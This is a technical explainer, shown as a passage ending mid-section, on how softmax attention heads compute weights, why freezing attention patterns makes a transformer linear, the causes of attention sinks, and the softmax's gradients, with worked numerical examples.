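# Softmax attention patterns and the practice of freezing them to make a transformer linear

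## How an attention head turns scores into weights and weights into output

Transformers use softmax attention to move information between positions in a text. They are the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and for that reason *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names them as the main subject of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

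At each position, an attention head computes a weight for every position it can read from and outputs the weighted sum of what it reads. A function called the softmax produces the weights, which differ from text to text. Interpretability researchers often record the weights on one prompt and then hold them constant, which they call freezing the attention pattern. The head's output is then a linear function of what it reads, so contributions from different sources add up and a researcher can trace each one separately. How much freezing leaves out depends on where the weights come from.

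### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. It then looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding is the starting value of a vector called the residual stream, which the model keeps for each position. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

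Researchers usually describe the contents of these vectors in terms of features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property, such as "this token is a first name". Features are usually learned by a sparse dictionary, a method that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that don't fit this description, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

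A standard transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP layers. The MLP layers process each position separately, so only the attention layers move information between positions.

### Queries, keys and scores

The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), had eight heads working in parallel in each attention layer. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. In the original model, the residual stream had 512 components and each query, key and value had 64. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much the second position's value contributes to the head's output at the first.

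The attention score of query position i for key position j is the scaled dot product of the two vectors:

```
s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head
```

Here d_head is the number of components in the query and the key. *Attention Is All You Need* explains the division by √d_head with a small calculation. If the components of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance d_head. With 64 components, the standard deviation is 8, so a dot product of 8 or −8 is not unusual. The softmax exponentiates its inputs, so a gap of 8 between two scores would give one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other. Dividing by √64 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7. The paper suggests that large unscaled dot products would slow training, because the softmax hardly responds to small changes once one score is much larger than the rest.

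A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so position i may attend only to itself and earlier positions. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every forbidden pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns those scores into weights of exactly zero.

One can also skip the queries and keys and write the score directly in terms of the vectors x_i and x_j that the head reads at the two positions, taken here as rows:

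```
s_ij = x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ / √d_head,   where W_QK = W_Q · W_Kᵀ
```

Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head that computes this score the QK circuit. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either the query-side or the key-side vector when the other is held fixed. Doubling either vector doubles the score, and doubling both quadruples it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) relies on this property to explain scores. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the linear transformation according to a token's position in the text. The paper notes that the score in these models also depends on positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

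### From scores to weights

The softmax exponentiates all the scores in a query's row and divides each result by their sum:

```
A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)
```

The sum runs over every position k that the mask allows. Each A_ij is an attention weight, the share of the head's attention that query position i gives to key position j. A head's weights on one input form its attention pattern, a square matrix A with one row per query. Each row sums to one. Because the weights in a row share a denominator, each weight depends on all the scores in that row, even though each score depends on only two positions.

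The running example is a text of three tokens, with the query at the third, which can attend to all three positions. Let d_head be 4 and let the query's dot products with the three keys be 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, let the values be the single numbers 1, 0 and −1 instead of vectors.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
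|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 0.575 |

The head's output at the third position is 0.575. The second token's value is zero, so it adds nothing to the weighted sum, but its score lowers the other two weights by adding 2.718 to the denominator, which totals 11.107. Without the second token, those weights would be 0.881 and 0.119, and the output would be 0.762.

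### From weights to output

In a real head the weighted sum of values is a vector of length d_head, and a fourth learned matrix, W_O, maps it back to the width of the residual stream. The computation thus has three steps after the softmax. The head multiplies each x_j by W_V to get the values, mixes the values according to the weights, and multiplies the mixture by W_O. Elhage and colleagues point out that all three are matrix multiplications and collapse into one expression. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the vectors that the head reads, one row per position. Then, leaving out bias terms, the head's output is

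```
H(X) = A(X) · X · W_OV,   where W_OV = W_V · W_O
```

The pattern A multiplies from the left and mixes positions. W_OV, called the OV circuit, multiplies from the right and applies the same linear map to the vector at each position before the head adds the result to the residual stream. After training, W_OV is the same for every prompt, while A changes with the prompt.

Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer a little differently. They join the results of all eight heads end to end and multiply the resulting vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own W_O and adding up the outputs, so researchers can study one head at a time.

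In the formula, the QK circuit determines where a head reads from, and the OV circuit separately determines what the head does with what it finds there. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al.) describes an effect of this separation in small models with a single attention layer. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The QK circuit can make "in" and "at" both read from "keep", and the OV circuit can make "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay". But what the OV circuit passes on from "keep" does not depend on which token is reading, so the same head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The paper reports that such errors are common in the heads it examined.

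### The input enters twice

X appears in two places in A(X) · X · W_OV: once as the material that the head moves, and once inside A. Suppose A is given. Then for any two inputs X and Y,

```
A · (X + Y) · W_OV = A · X · W_OV + A · Y · W_OV
```

and the output is linear in the input. Now let A depend on X as it does in the running model. The scores multiply X by itself, and the softmax exponentiates the result and divides by a sum, so A is not linear in X and neither is the head.

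Doubling the whole input in the three-token example changes the values to 2, 0 and −2. If the weights are frozen at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the output doubles to 1.150, as linearity requires. But the query and keys also double, so the true scores become 8, 4 and 0. The recomputed weights are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, and the output is 1.963. The normalisation step in a real transformer would cancel an exact doubling, but it preserves changes in the direction of the vectors, which also shift the scores.

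*What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2025) writes self-attention in the same form and notes that the data X enters three times, as queries, keys and values. The output's sensitivity to the value matrix W_V grows at most in proportion to the size of X, because the entries of A lie between 0 and 1 and X otherwise enters only as the thing being averaged. Its sensitivity to W_Q or W_K can grow with the cube of the size of X, because a change to either matrix acts through the queries, keys and values together. The paper studies why transformers are hard to optimise, but this asymmetry also matters for explaining a head, because the dependence on X through the values is simple and nearly all the difficulty comes from A.

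### The other nonlinear parts

Layer normalisation and MLP layers, like attention patterns, are obstacles to a linear description of a transformer. At each position, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned weight and bias to each entry. The division is nonlinear because the standard deviation depends on the input, while the other steps are a fixed linear map plus a constant. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (the original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix.

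Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, say that MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators must all be dealt with before the interactions inside a model become linear. Holding A constant deals only with the attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues could do more with this step than most because they worked mainly with toy transformers that have no MLP layers, and they set normalisation aside. They say they cannot linearise through MLP layers as they did through attention.

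### Linear attention is a different thing

Linear attention, which is easily confused with freezing attention patterns, is a family of architectures that replace the softmax to reduce computation. In softmax attention every query needs its own dot product with every key, so computation grows with the square of the text's length N. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) replaces the exponential exp(q · k / √d_head) with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a fixed function applied to queries and keys separately. The query then factors out of the sum over tokens, so the model can add up the products of φ(k_j) and v_j once and reuse the total for every query. This makes computation grow with N instead of N². The paper reports speedups of up to 4,000 times for generating very long sequences.

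"Linear" here describes how computation grows with length. The weights in such a layer still depend on the queries and keys, so X enters in more than one place and the output is not a linear function of X. To freeze a pattern, the researcher runs the model on a prompt with its trained softmax and stores the resulting weights. This saves no computation, but holding those weights fixed makes the map from X to the output linear for that prompt.

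Linear attention also does not reproduce the softmax exactly. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that matching the exponential would require a feature map φ with infinitely many dimensions. Practical substitutes may focus attention less sharply on individual tokens. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), this can hurt copying and retrieval, where a head has to pick out one particular token.

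Many recent models therefore mix the two. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 48-layer model with 12 softmax layers, for exact recall over the whole text, and 36 linear-attention layers. Qwen3.5 has the same one-to-three ratio. In models like these, freezing every softmax pattern leaves most of the movement between positions nonlinear, and the softmax layers depend on the linear-attention layers. In the hybrids examined in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), removing the earliest linear-attention layer cut retrieval accuracy to 0.05 or less, even with all softmax layers intact. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Qwen3.5's softmax layers also gate their output, multiplying it entry by entry. If such a gate depends on the layer's input, as gates usually do, a researcher has to hold it constant along with A to make the layer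 linear.

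## What softmax normalisation computes

Softmax exponentiates each attention score, which turns a sum of terms in the score into a product of factors. It then divides by the row's sum so that the weights add up to one, which means one token can gain weight only if others lose it. These two steps determine what a head can compute from a text, and they help explain why trained models direct so much attention to a first token that carries almost no information.

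### Factors, ratios and shifts

A score is usually a sum of several terms, since the query and the key each combine several pieces of information. Because exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), a term t multiplies the token's exponentiated score by exp(t), whatever the other terms are. A term of 2 multiplies it by about 7.4, and a term of −2 divides it by the same amount.

The shared denominator cancels from the ratio of any two weights in a row:

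```
A_ij / A_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik)
```

The ratio of two tokens' attention weights depends only on those two tokens' scores. With three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, the first token's weight is e² ≈ 7.39 times the third's. Removing the second token raises both weights but leaves this ratio unchanged.

*MORE* (2026), a method for generating images with several chosen subjects, uses this property to steer attention. It adds a bonus to the scores between a subject's region of the image and the words that describe that subject. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of attending to those words by at least 7.4, whatever the head's other scores are. The bonus shrinks during generation, and by step 27 it multiplies the odds by 1.1. Removing a token completely requires a mask of minus infinity, because any finite bonus or penalty leaves the token some weight.

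Unlike the ratio between two weights, an individual weight depends on every score in the row. If the second token's score rises from 1 to 2, the denominator grows from 11.107 to 15.778 and the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The first and third tokens each lose 30% of their weight, although their scores stayed the same.

Adding the same constant to every score in a row does not change the softmax weights, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A row where every token matches the query badly can therefore produce the same pattern as one where every token matches it well.

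This shift invariance also makes some parameters irrelevant. The heads of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, add a learned bias vector to every query and another to every key. The key bias adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it cancels. The query bias does affect the weights, because it adds its dot product with each key, which differs from token to token.

### Averages, frequencies and best matches

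If all n tokens have the same score, each gets a weight of 1/n and the head outputs the mean of their values. If the head instead gives one group of tokens equal scores and all others much lower ones, it averages over that group.

An average can also measure how common something is. If all scores are equal and the value is 1 for commas and 0 for other tokens, the output is the fraction of tokens that are commas. Three commas in 30 tokens and 30 commas in 300 both give 0.1, so the head measures relative frequency and cannot count. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) contrasts this with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not normalise. Repeating the whole text would double the output of ReLU attention but leave the average unchanged, so ReLU attention needs an extra scaling step to compute averages.

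When one token's score exceeds all the others by a gap Δ, and the others are equal, its weight is

```
1 / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−Δ))
```

If one token among 1,001 scores 10 higher than each of the others, its weight is 0.96 and the head nearly copies its value. With 100,001 tokens, the same gap gives a weight of only 0.18. If two tokens tie for the best match, they share the weight, and the head outputs the average of their values.

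### Detecting whether a match is present

Some token always has the highest score, so a best-match head returns a value even when nothing in the text is relevant. A default token solves this problem. Suppose one token has a score of c for every query, and the other tokens have scores a_j. Together, the others receive

```
m = Σ exp(a_j) / (exp(c) + Σ exp(a_j)) = σ(LSE(a) − c)
```

Here LSE(a) is the logarithm of Σ exp(a_j), which is close to the largest score when one token dominates. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at x = 0. The share m is therefore a soft threshold for the presence of a match, and c sets its level. For example, let c be 7, let matching tokens score 10 and let all others score 0:

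| Other tokens in the text | Σ exp(a_j) | Share m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 non-matches | 50 | 0.04 |
| 49 non-matches and 1 match | 22,075 | 0.95 |
| 48 non-matches and 2 matches | 44,101 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 non-matches | 1,000 | 0.48 |

The second match hardly changes the share, so m indicates whether a match exists much better than how many there are. One weakness of the mechanism is that non-matches add up. In the last row, a thousand of them together take almost half of the attention.

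If the default token's value is zero, the head's output is m times the weighted average of the other tokens' values. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and describes m as an implicit gate on the head's output. The default token doesn't change the relative weights among the other tokens, so the gate is a separate factor from the weights that determine which of those tokens the head reads.

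Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B and compared the head to an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it; otherwise, it attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The apostrophe's value vector is the longest they measured and the beginning token's is the shortest, so the head writes a large update after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

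### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many queries, regardless of its meaning. In language models it is usually the first token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the first position receives about 40% of all attention in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Barbero and colleagues found that the average weight on the first token exceeds 0.8 in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

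The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives the usual explanation for attention sinks, which is that the weights in a row must sum to one even when no token is relevant. The surplus weight does least harm on a token whose value is close to zero. Fu and colleagues found such near-zero values at the first token in several models, and setting the value to exactly zero barely reduced performance.

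Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested how normalisation affects attention sinks. They trained models with one billion parameters, some with softmax attention and some with a sigmoid of each score and no normalisation. They measured sinks as the share of heads with an average weight above 0.3 on the first token, which was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with sigmoid. Validation loss hardly changed (3.10 against 3.07). In models of about 60 million parameters, the share was 0.4% for unnormalised sigmoid attention and 30.2% once they normalised it. Dividing by the sum therefore appears to matter more for sinks than the exponential does.

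Ran-Milo proved that a softmax head needs a sink for some tasks. In the task he studied, a head must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears and zero at every other position. If the head puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, their values must be close to zero, and the head then cannot reproduce their average at the trigger. It must instead put nearly all the weight on a token that carries no content. The theorem requires this at every non-trigger position in a single-layer model, and in at least one layer at some position in deeper models. ReLU attention can solve the same task with no weight on the first token.

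The proof shows why a head that must sometimes output nothing develops a sink, but not why so many heads in real models need to be idle. Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging across many layers makes the vectors at different positions too similar. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the beginning token. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and found that sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer ones.

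Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, likewise identify training length and the number of dimensions in each head as main causes of sinks. They also suppressed sinks without making language modelling worse, so a good model does not need them. This is compatible with Ran-Milo's result, which concerns what plain softmax attention needs for one type of task.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. Changing only the objective removed almost all of the sink from an otherwise identical model. This conclusion is compatible with the normalisation account if the objective determines whether heads need to output nothing, and normalisation makes a sink the way they can do so. Their models had only about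 a million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

The mechanism that produces the attention sink differs between architectures. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in the smallest GPT-2 largely to the query bias. Every query includes this vector, and its dot product with the first token's key gives that token a high score regardless of the rest of the query. Setting the query biases to zero sharply reduces the sink.

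A head with an attention sink is not always idle. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, and setting those vectors to zero changed little. Others had value vectors of normal length and added roughly the same vector to every position, and removing that contribution changed the model's final representations. The two kinds look alike in an attention pattern, so a researcher who sees a weight of 0.9 on the first token has to check the length of that token's value vector before concluding that the head contributed nothing.

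### Attention without the constraint

One way to free a head from having to distribute all its attention is to add a learned number to the denominator:

```
A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik))
```

The number b is the score of a virtual default token with no value vector. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use one such score per head. In the running example, b = 1 adds 2.718 to the denominator, the weights fall to 0.534, 0.197 and 0.072, and the output falls from 0.575 to 0.462. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding this token is the same as multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by the gate σ(LSE(s) − b), which is 0.803 here. Freezing still makes such a head linear, but the recorded weights in each row sum to less than one.

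The extra term also breaks shift invariance. *Heads of Security* (2026), which adds learned biases to attention scores to defend against malicious instructions hidden in a text, describes the effect for gpt-oss. Adding the same bias to every real token's score shifts attention between those tokens and the virtual one, and the bias cancels only if the virtual token receives it too. The overall level of the scores, which doesn't affect a plain softmax, therefore affects how strongly the head writes.

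This design is especially useful in sliding-window layers, where each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so the first token soon drops out of reach and can no longer act as a sink. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes tests on a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 57.3 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU when every layer could attend to the whole text. Replacing most of those layers with sliding-window layers with a 128-token window lowered the score to 54.9, and adding the learned term raised it to 58.3. But *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that its mixture of sliding-window and full-attention layers still performed worse than full attention with the same kind of term. Adding key and value heads to the sliding-window layers closed most of the gap.

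The learned term does not reliably remove the first-token sink either. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a trial in which the term absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. The developers saw no consistent gain and left the term out. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that gpt-oss still has first-token sinks in its middle layers. The paper suggests that these models use the first token to add a constant vector to the output, which the learned term cannot do because it has no value vector. In Gu and colleagues' small models, however, a learned virtual token with zero value eliminated the first-token sink. That token had a full key vector, so its score could vary with the query, while gpt-oss uses a fixed number as the score.

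Another approach is to leave the softmax unchanged and multiply the head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is a sigmoid of a linear function of the vector at the query position, and a value close to 0 nearly shuts the head off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several versions in 15-billion-parameter models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*.

| Gate on the head's output | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
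|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each output component | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Gates limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, whose value depends on the query position and can fall close to zero. This is what we would expect if the sink serves to switch off individual heads for particular queries. But perplexity improves in every gated version, including the one that leaves the sink almost intact, so removing the sink cannot explain the whole benefit. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between the value and output matrices.

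The gated models' advantage in long texts appeared mainly beyond the length used in training. At 32,000 tokens, gated models scored 79.8 on RULER, a long-context benchmark, and ungated models scored 79.5. After the context length was extended to 128,000 tokens, the scores were 58.8 and 31.7.

Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the reduction in their million-parameter models. In Fesser and colleagues' vision transformers, gating eliminated the idle kind of sink but increased the kind that adds a shared vector. A gate gives heads another way to output nothing but does not replace a sink that distributes information.

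### Content and position as separate factors

The product rule also makes it possible to separate where a head looks from what it looks for. Suppose that each key is the sum of a part that depends on the token's content and a part that depends only on its position. For a given query, the score is then a sum of two terms, and its exponential is a product p_j · f_j, where p_j comes from the position and f_j from the content. The positional pattern is the softmax of the position terms alone:

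```
pos_j = p_j / Σ_k p_k
A_j = pos_j · f_j / Σ_k pos_k · f_k
```

The positional shares are the pattern the head would produce if every token had the same content. The denominator in the second line is the average content factor in the text, weighted by positional share. Each token's weight is its positional share multiplied by the ratio of its content factor to that average. If three tokens have positional shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and content factors of 4, 1 and 1, the average factor is 1.6 and the weights are 0.5, 0.19 and 0.31.

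The first layer of GPT-2 small comes close to this ideal because its input is the sum of a token embedding and a learned position embedding. Layer normalisation divides that sum by a number that depends on both embeddings, but the number varies so little that treating it as constant introduces only a small error. The positional patterns of the twelve heads also keep much the same shape across queries.

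Three of these heads (3, 4 and 7, counting from 0) concentrate on roughly the last five tokens, which makes them suitable for recognising words that the tokeniser has split into fragments. Six others (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have a positional pattern that decays over about 50 tokens and mostly average over the recent text. Their content factors adjust this average, so that head 6 gives more weight to keywords and head 8 gives more weight to common words such as "the".

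Heads 1 and 5 both attend to earlier copies of the current token, so their content factors are similar. Head 1's positional pattern decays, so it attends to nearby copies, while head 5's is almost uniform, so it attends to copies anywhere in the text. Looking at the content and positional factors separately shows this difference more directly than comparing attention patterns on individual prompts.

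The factorisation also shows when competition between tokens matters. If a positional pattern covers m tokens evenly and their content factors vary independently, the variance of the average factor is 1/m of the variance of a single one. The denominator in the six broad heads therefore stays fairly steady across passages of the same kind, so each token's weight depends mostly on its own position and content. In heads 3, 4 and 7, which cover only a few tokens, the denominator changes sharply with the words. The end-of-text token that opens a text has a large content factor, so it acts as a sink and lowers the other weights for about the first 50 positions.

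How far the factorisation holds depends on how a model encodes position. Among the schemes Gu and colleagues list, ALiBi adds a term to each score that depends only on the distance between the two tokens, so the factorisation is exact. Rotary embeddings instead rotate the query and key by angles that depend on their positions, so the effect of distance depends on the content of both vectors.

In GPT-2's later layers, averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts gives an estimate of the positional part, up to a constant that the softmax ignores. The estimate is rough because by then the model has computed other positional information, such as which sentence a token is in, that varies from text to text.

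## The derivative of the softmax and the two routes through a head

Changing one attention score changes every weight in its row. For a small change in the score, the derivative of the softmax gives how much each weight changes. Combined with what each token contributes to the head's output, it also gives the effect on anything the model computes later.

### From scores to weights

Fix one query and drop its index, so that s_j and A_j are the score and weight of token j. The logarithm of a weight is

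```
log A_j = s_j − log Σ_k exp(s_k)
```

The derivative of the last term with respect to any score is that token's weight. Differentiating both sides and multiplying by the weight on the left gives two cases:

```
∂A_j/∂s_j = A_j · (1 − A_j)
∂A_k/∂s_j = −A_j · A_k        for k ≠ j
```

The full table of these derivatives is the Jacobian of the softmax. If α is the row of weights written as a column, the Jacobian is diag(α) − ααᵀ, where diag(α) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the running example, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the Jacobian is

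| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |
| Score 2 | −0.163 | 0.185 | −0.022 |
| Score 3 | −0.060 | −0.022 | 0.082 |

Raising the first score by 0.1 increases the first weight by about 0.022. The second weight falls by 0.016 and the third by 0.006, in proportion to their original values.

### From weights to later quantities

Let z be any number that the model computes from the head's output, such as the logit of the predicted token (its score before conversion to a probability). Let g_j be the derivative of z with respect to the weight A_j, with the other weights held fixed. Because the head's output is a weighted sum of values, g_j is the dot product of token j's value with the gradient of z with respect to that output. It measures how strongly token j's value raises z.

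The chain rule adds up the effects of s_j on all the weights:

```
∂z/∂s_j = Σ_k g_k · ∂A_k/∂s_j = A_j · (g_j − ḡ),   where ḡ = Σ_k A_k · g_k
```

A score gradient is therefore the token's weight times the difference between its contribution and the attention-weighted average. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the same result as a sum over pairs of tokens:

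```
∂z/∂s_j = A_j · Σ_k A_k · (g_j − g_k)
```

The two forms are equal because the weights sum to one. In the pairwise form, each term is the effect of moving weight from token k to token j.

In the running example, the values are 1, 0 and −1. If z is the output itself, these are also the g_j, and ḡ is 0.575. The score gradients are

```
0.665 · ( 1 − 0.575) =  0.283
0.245 · ( 0 − 0.575) = −0.141
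0.090 · (−1 − 0.575) = −0.142
```

The second token has a negative gradient even though its value is zero, because any weight it gains comes mostly from the first token. The third token has slightly more than a third of the second's weight, but its value is much further from the average, so the two tokens' gradients are almost equal.

When z is the training loss, the same formula describes how a head learns which tokens to attend to. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, call the difference from the average, with its sign reversed, a token's advantage. Gradient descent raises the scores of tokens whose values reduce the loss more than the row's average does, and lowers the others.

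### When the score gradient vanishes

Separating token j from the rest of the row gives a third form, where ḡ_rest is the attention-weighted average of g over the other tokens:

```
∂z/∂s_j = A_j · (1 − A_j) · (g_j − ḡ_rest)
```

The gradient is small when any of the three factors is small. The first factor is small when the token has almost no weight, and the second is small when the token has almost all the weight. The product of these two factors peaks at 0.25, when the token has half the weight.

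If one token has all the weight, every entry of the Jacobian is zero, as *Echo* (2026) notes, so the gradient with respect to every score in the row is zero. Researchers call a row close to this limit saturated. If the first token is an attention sink with a weight of 0.95, the product of the first two factors falls to 0.0475. *When Attention Collapses* (2024) proves that if all queries put all but a share ε of their attention on the same sink, the gradients of W_Q and W_K shrink in proportion to ε.

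The third factor is small when the tokens contribute nearly the same thing. If all values in a row are equal, moving weight between them does not change the head's output, and *Mean Mode Screaming* (Lu, 2026) proves that the score gradients are exactly zero. Lu observed this effect in a 400-layer image-generation transformer whose training collapsed. As the vectors at different positions became nearly identical, the query and key gradients fell by a factor of about 10,000, while those for W_O stayed nonzero. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) had already shown, assuming uniform attention, that query and key gradients vanish at the start of training if the token representations have collapsed to rank one, meaning they are all multiples of one vector.

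The values need to agree only in their effect on z, and only among tokens that receive attention. Suppose that g is the same for every token with a weight above some small ε. Edin and colleagues prove that the score gradient of each such token is then at most

```
ε · A_j · Σ |g_j − g_k|
```

with the sum running over the tokens whose weights are ε or less. In their example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Each of the first two tokens supplies half of the output, but both score gradients are zero, because if one token loses weight, the other gains it. Lowering both scores far enough does change the output. They call this attention self-repair.

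A score can therefore matter even when its gradient vanishes. If the gradient is small because the token has almost none or almost all of the attention weight, a large enough change in its score can still have a large effect on z. But if g_j equals ḡ_rest and z is linear in the output, changing s_j alone has no effect, however large the change.

### Why the gradients in a row sum to zero

The three gradients in the example, 0.283, −0.141 and −0.142, add up to zero. This holds for every row and every z, since

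```
Σ_j A_j · (g_j − ḡ) = ḡ − ḡ = 0
```

The sum is the rate at which z changes when every score in the row rises by the same amount. This rate is zero because the softmax is shift-invariant.

The gradient of the key bias is the query times this sum, so it is also zero, and training cannot make use of that bias. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) contrasts the key bias with the value bias, which the head adds to its output unchanged because the weights sum to one. Adding 1 to all values in the running example raises the output to 1.575 but does not change the score gradients, because every g_j and their average rise by the same amount.

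Fast implementations of attention compute the centred form directly. *FlashAttention* (2022) describes a widely used method that avoids storing the whole attention pattern. The method computes ḡ as the dot product of the head's output with the gradient at that output, which avoids a sum over the row. This works because the output is a weighted average of the values, and ḡ is the same weighted average of the values' dot products with that gradient. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) uses the same shortcut with numbers stored in four bits.

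Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention*, tested what happens when an implementation breaks the zero-sum rule. Software usually subtracts the largest score in a row before exponentiating, and can treat that maximum as a constant in the backward pass because its gradient cancels. Zhu and colleagues instead approximated the exponential from a few grid points placed between each row's smallest and largest scores. They applied a stop-gradient to those two scores, which makes the backward pass treat them as constants. This left the attention weights unchanged, but the gradients in a row no longer summed to zero. Training looked normal for 25 to 30 million tokens and then diverged. Restoring the zero sum did not fix the problem, so gradients can sum to zero and still be wrong.

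### Small changes and large ones

A gradient describes the response to a very small change in a score, but the response changes as the weights move. In the running example, suppose that the third token's score varies while everything else, including all the values, stays fixed:

| Third score | Third weight | Output | Gradient of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.002 | 0.728 | −0.003 |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.575 | −0.142 |
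| 1 | 0.212 | 0.364 | −0.289 |
| 2 | 0.422 | 0 | −0.422 |
| 4 | 0.844 | −0.730 | −0.228 |
| 6 | 0.976 | −0.958 | −0.041 |

Raising the score from 0 to 2 gives the first and third tokens equal weight, so their values cancel and the output falls from 0.575 to 0. The gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 2 × 0.142 = 0.284, about half the true effect, because the gradient triples in size as the score rises. A frozen pattern predicts no change, since it keeps the old weights and the values have not changed.

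The error can also go the other way. If the third score drops from 0 to −4, the first-order estimate is that the output rises by 0.567, to 1.142, which is impossible because no weighted average of these values can exceed 1. The true rise is 0.153. Attribution patching can make both kinds of error because it estimates the effect of replacing an activation as the change in the activation times a gradient.

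### The value path and the pattern path

In most experiments, the values change as well as the scores, because queries, keys and values all come from the residual stream. Let V be the matrix of values. The matrix W_O acts on the result linearly, so it can be left out here. If the pattern changes by ΔA and the values by ΔV, the head's output changes by

```
(A + ΔA)·(V + ΔV) − A·V = A·ΔV + ΔA·V + ΔA·ΔV
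```

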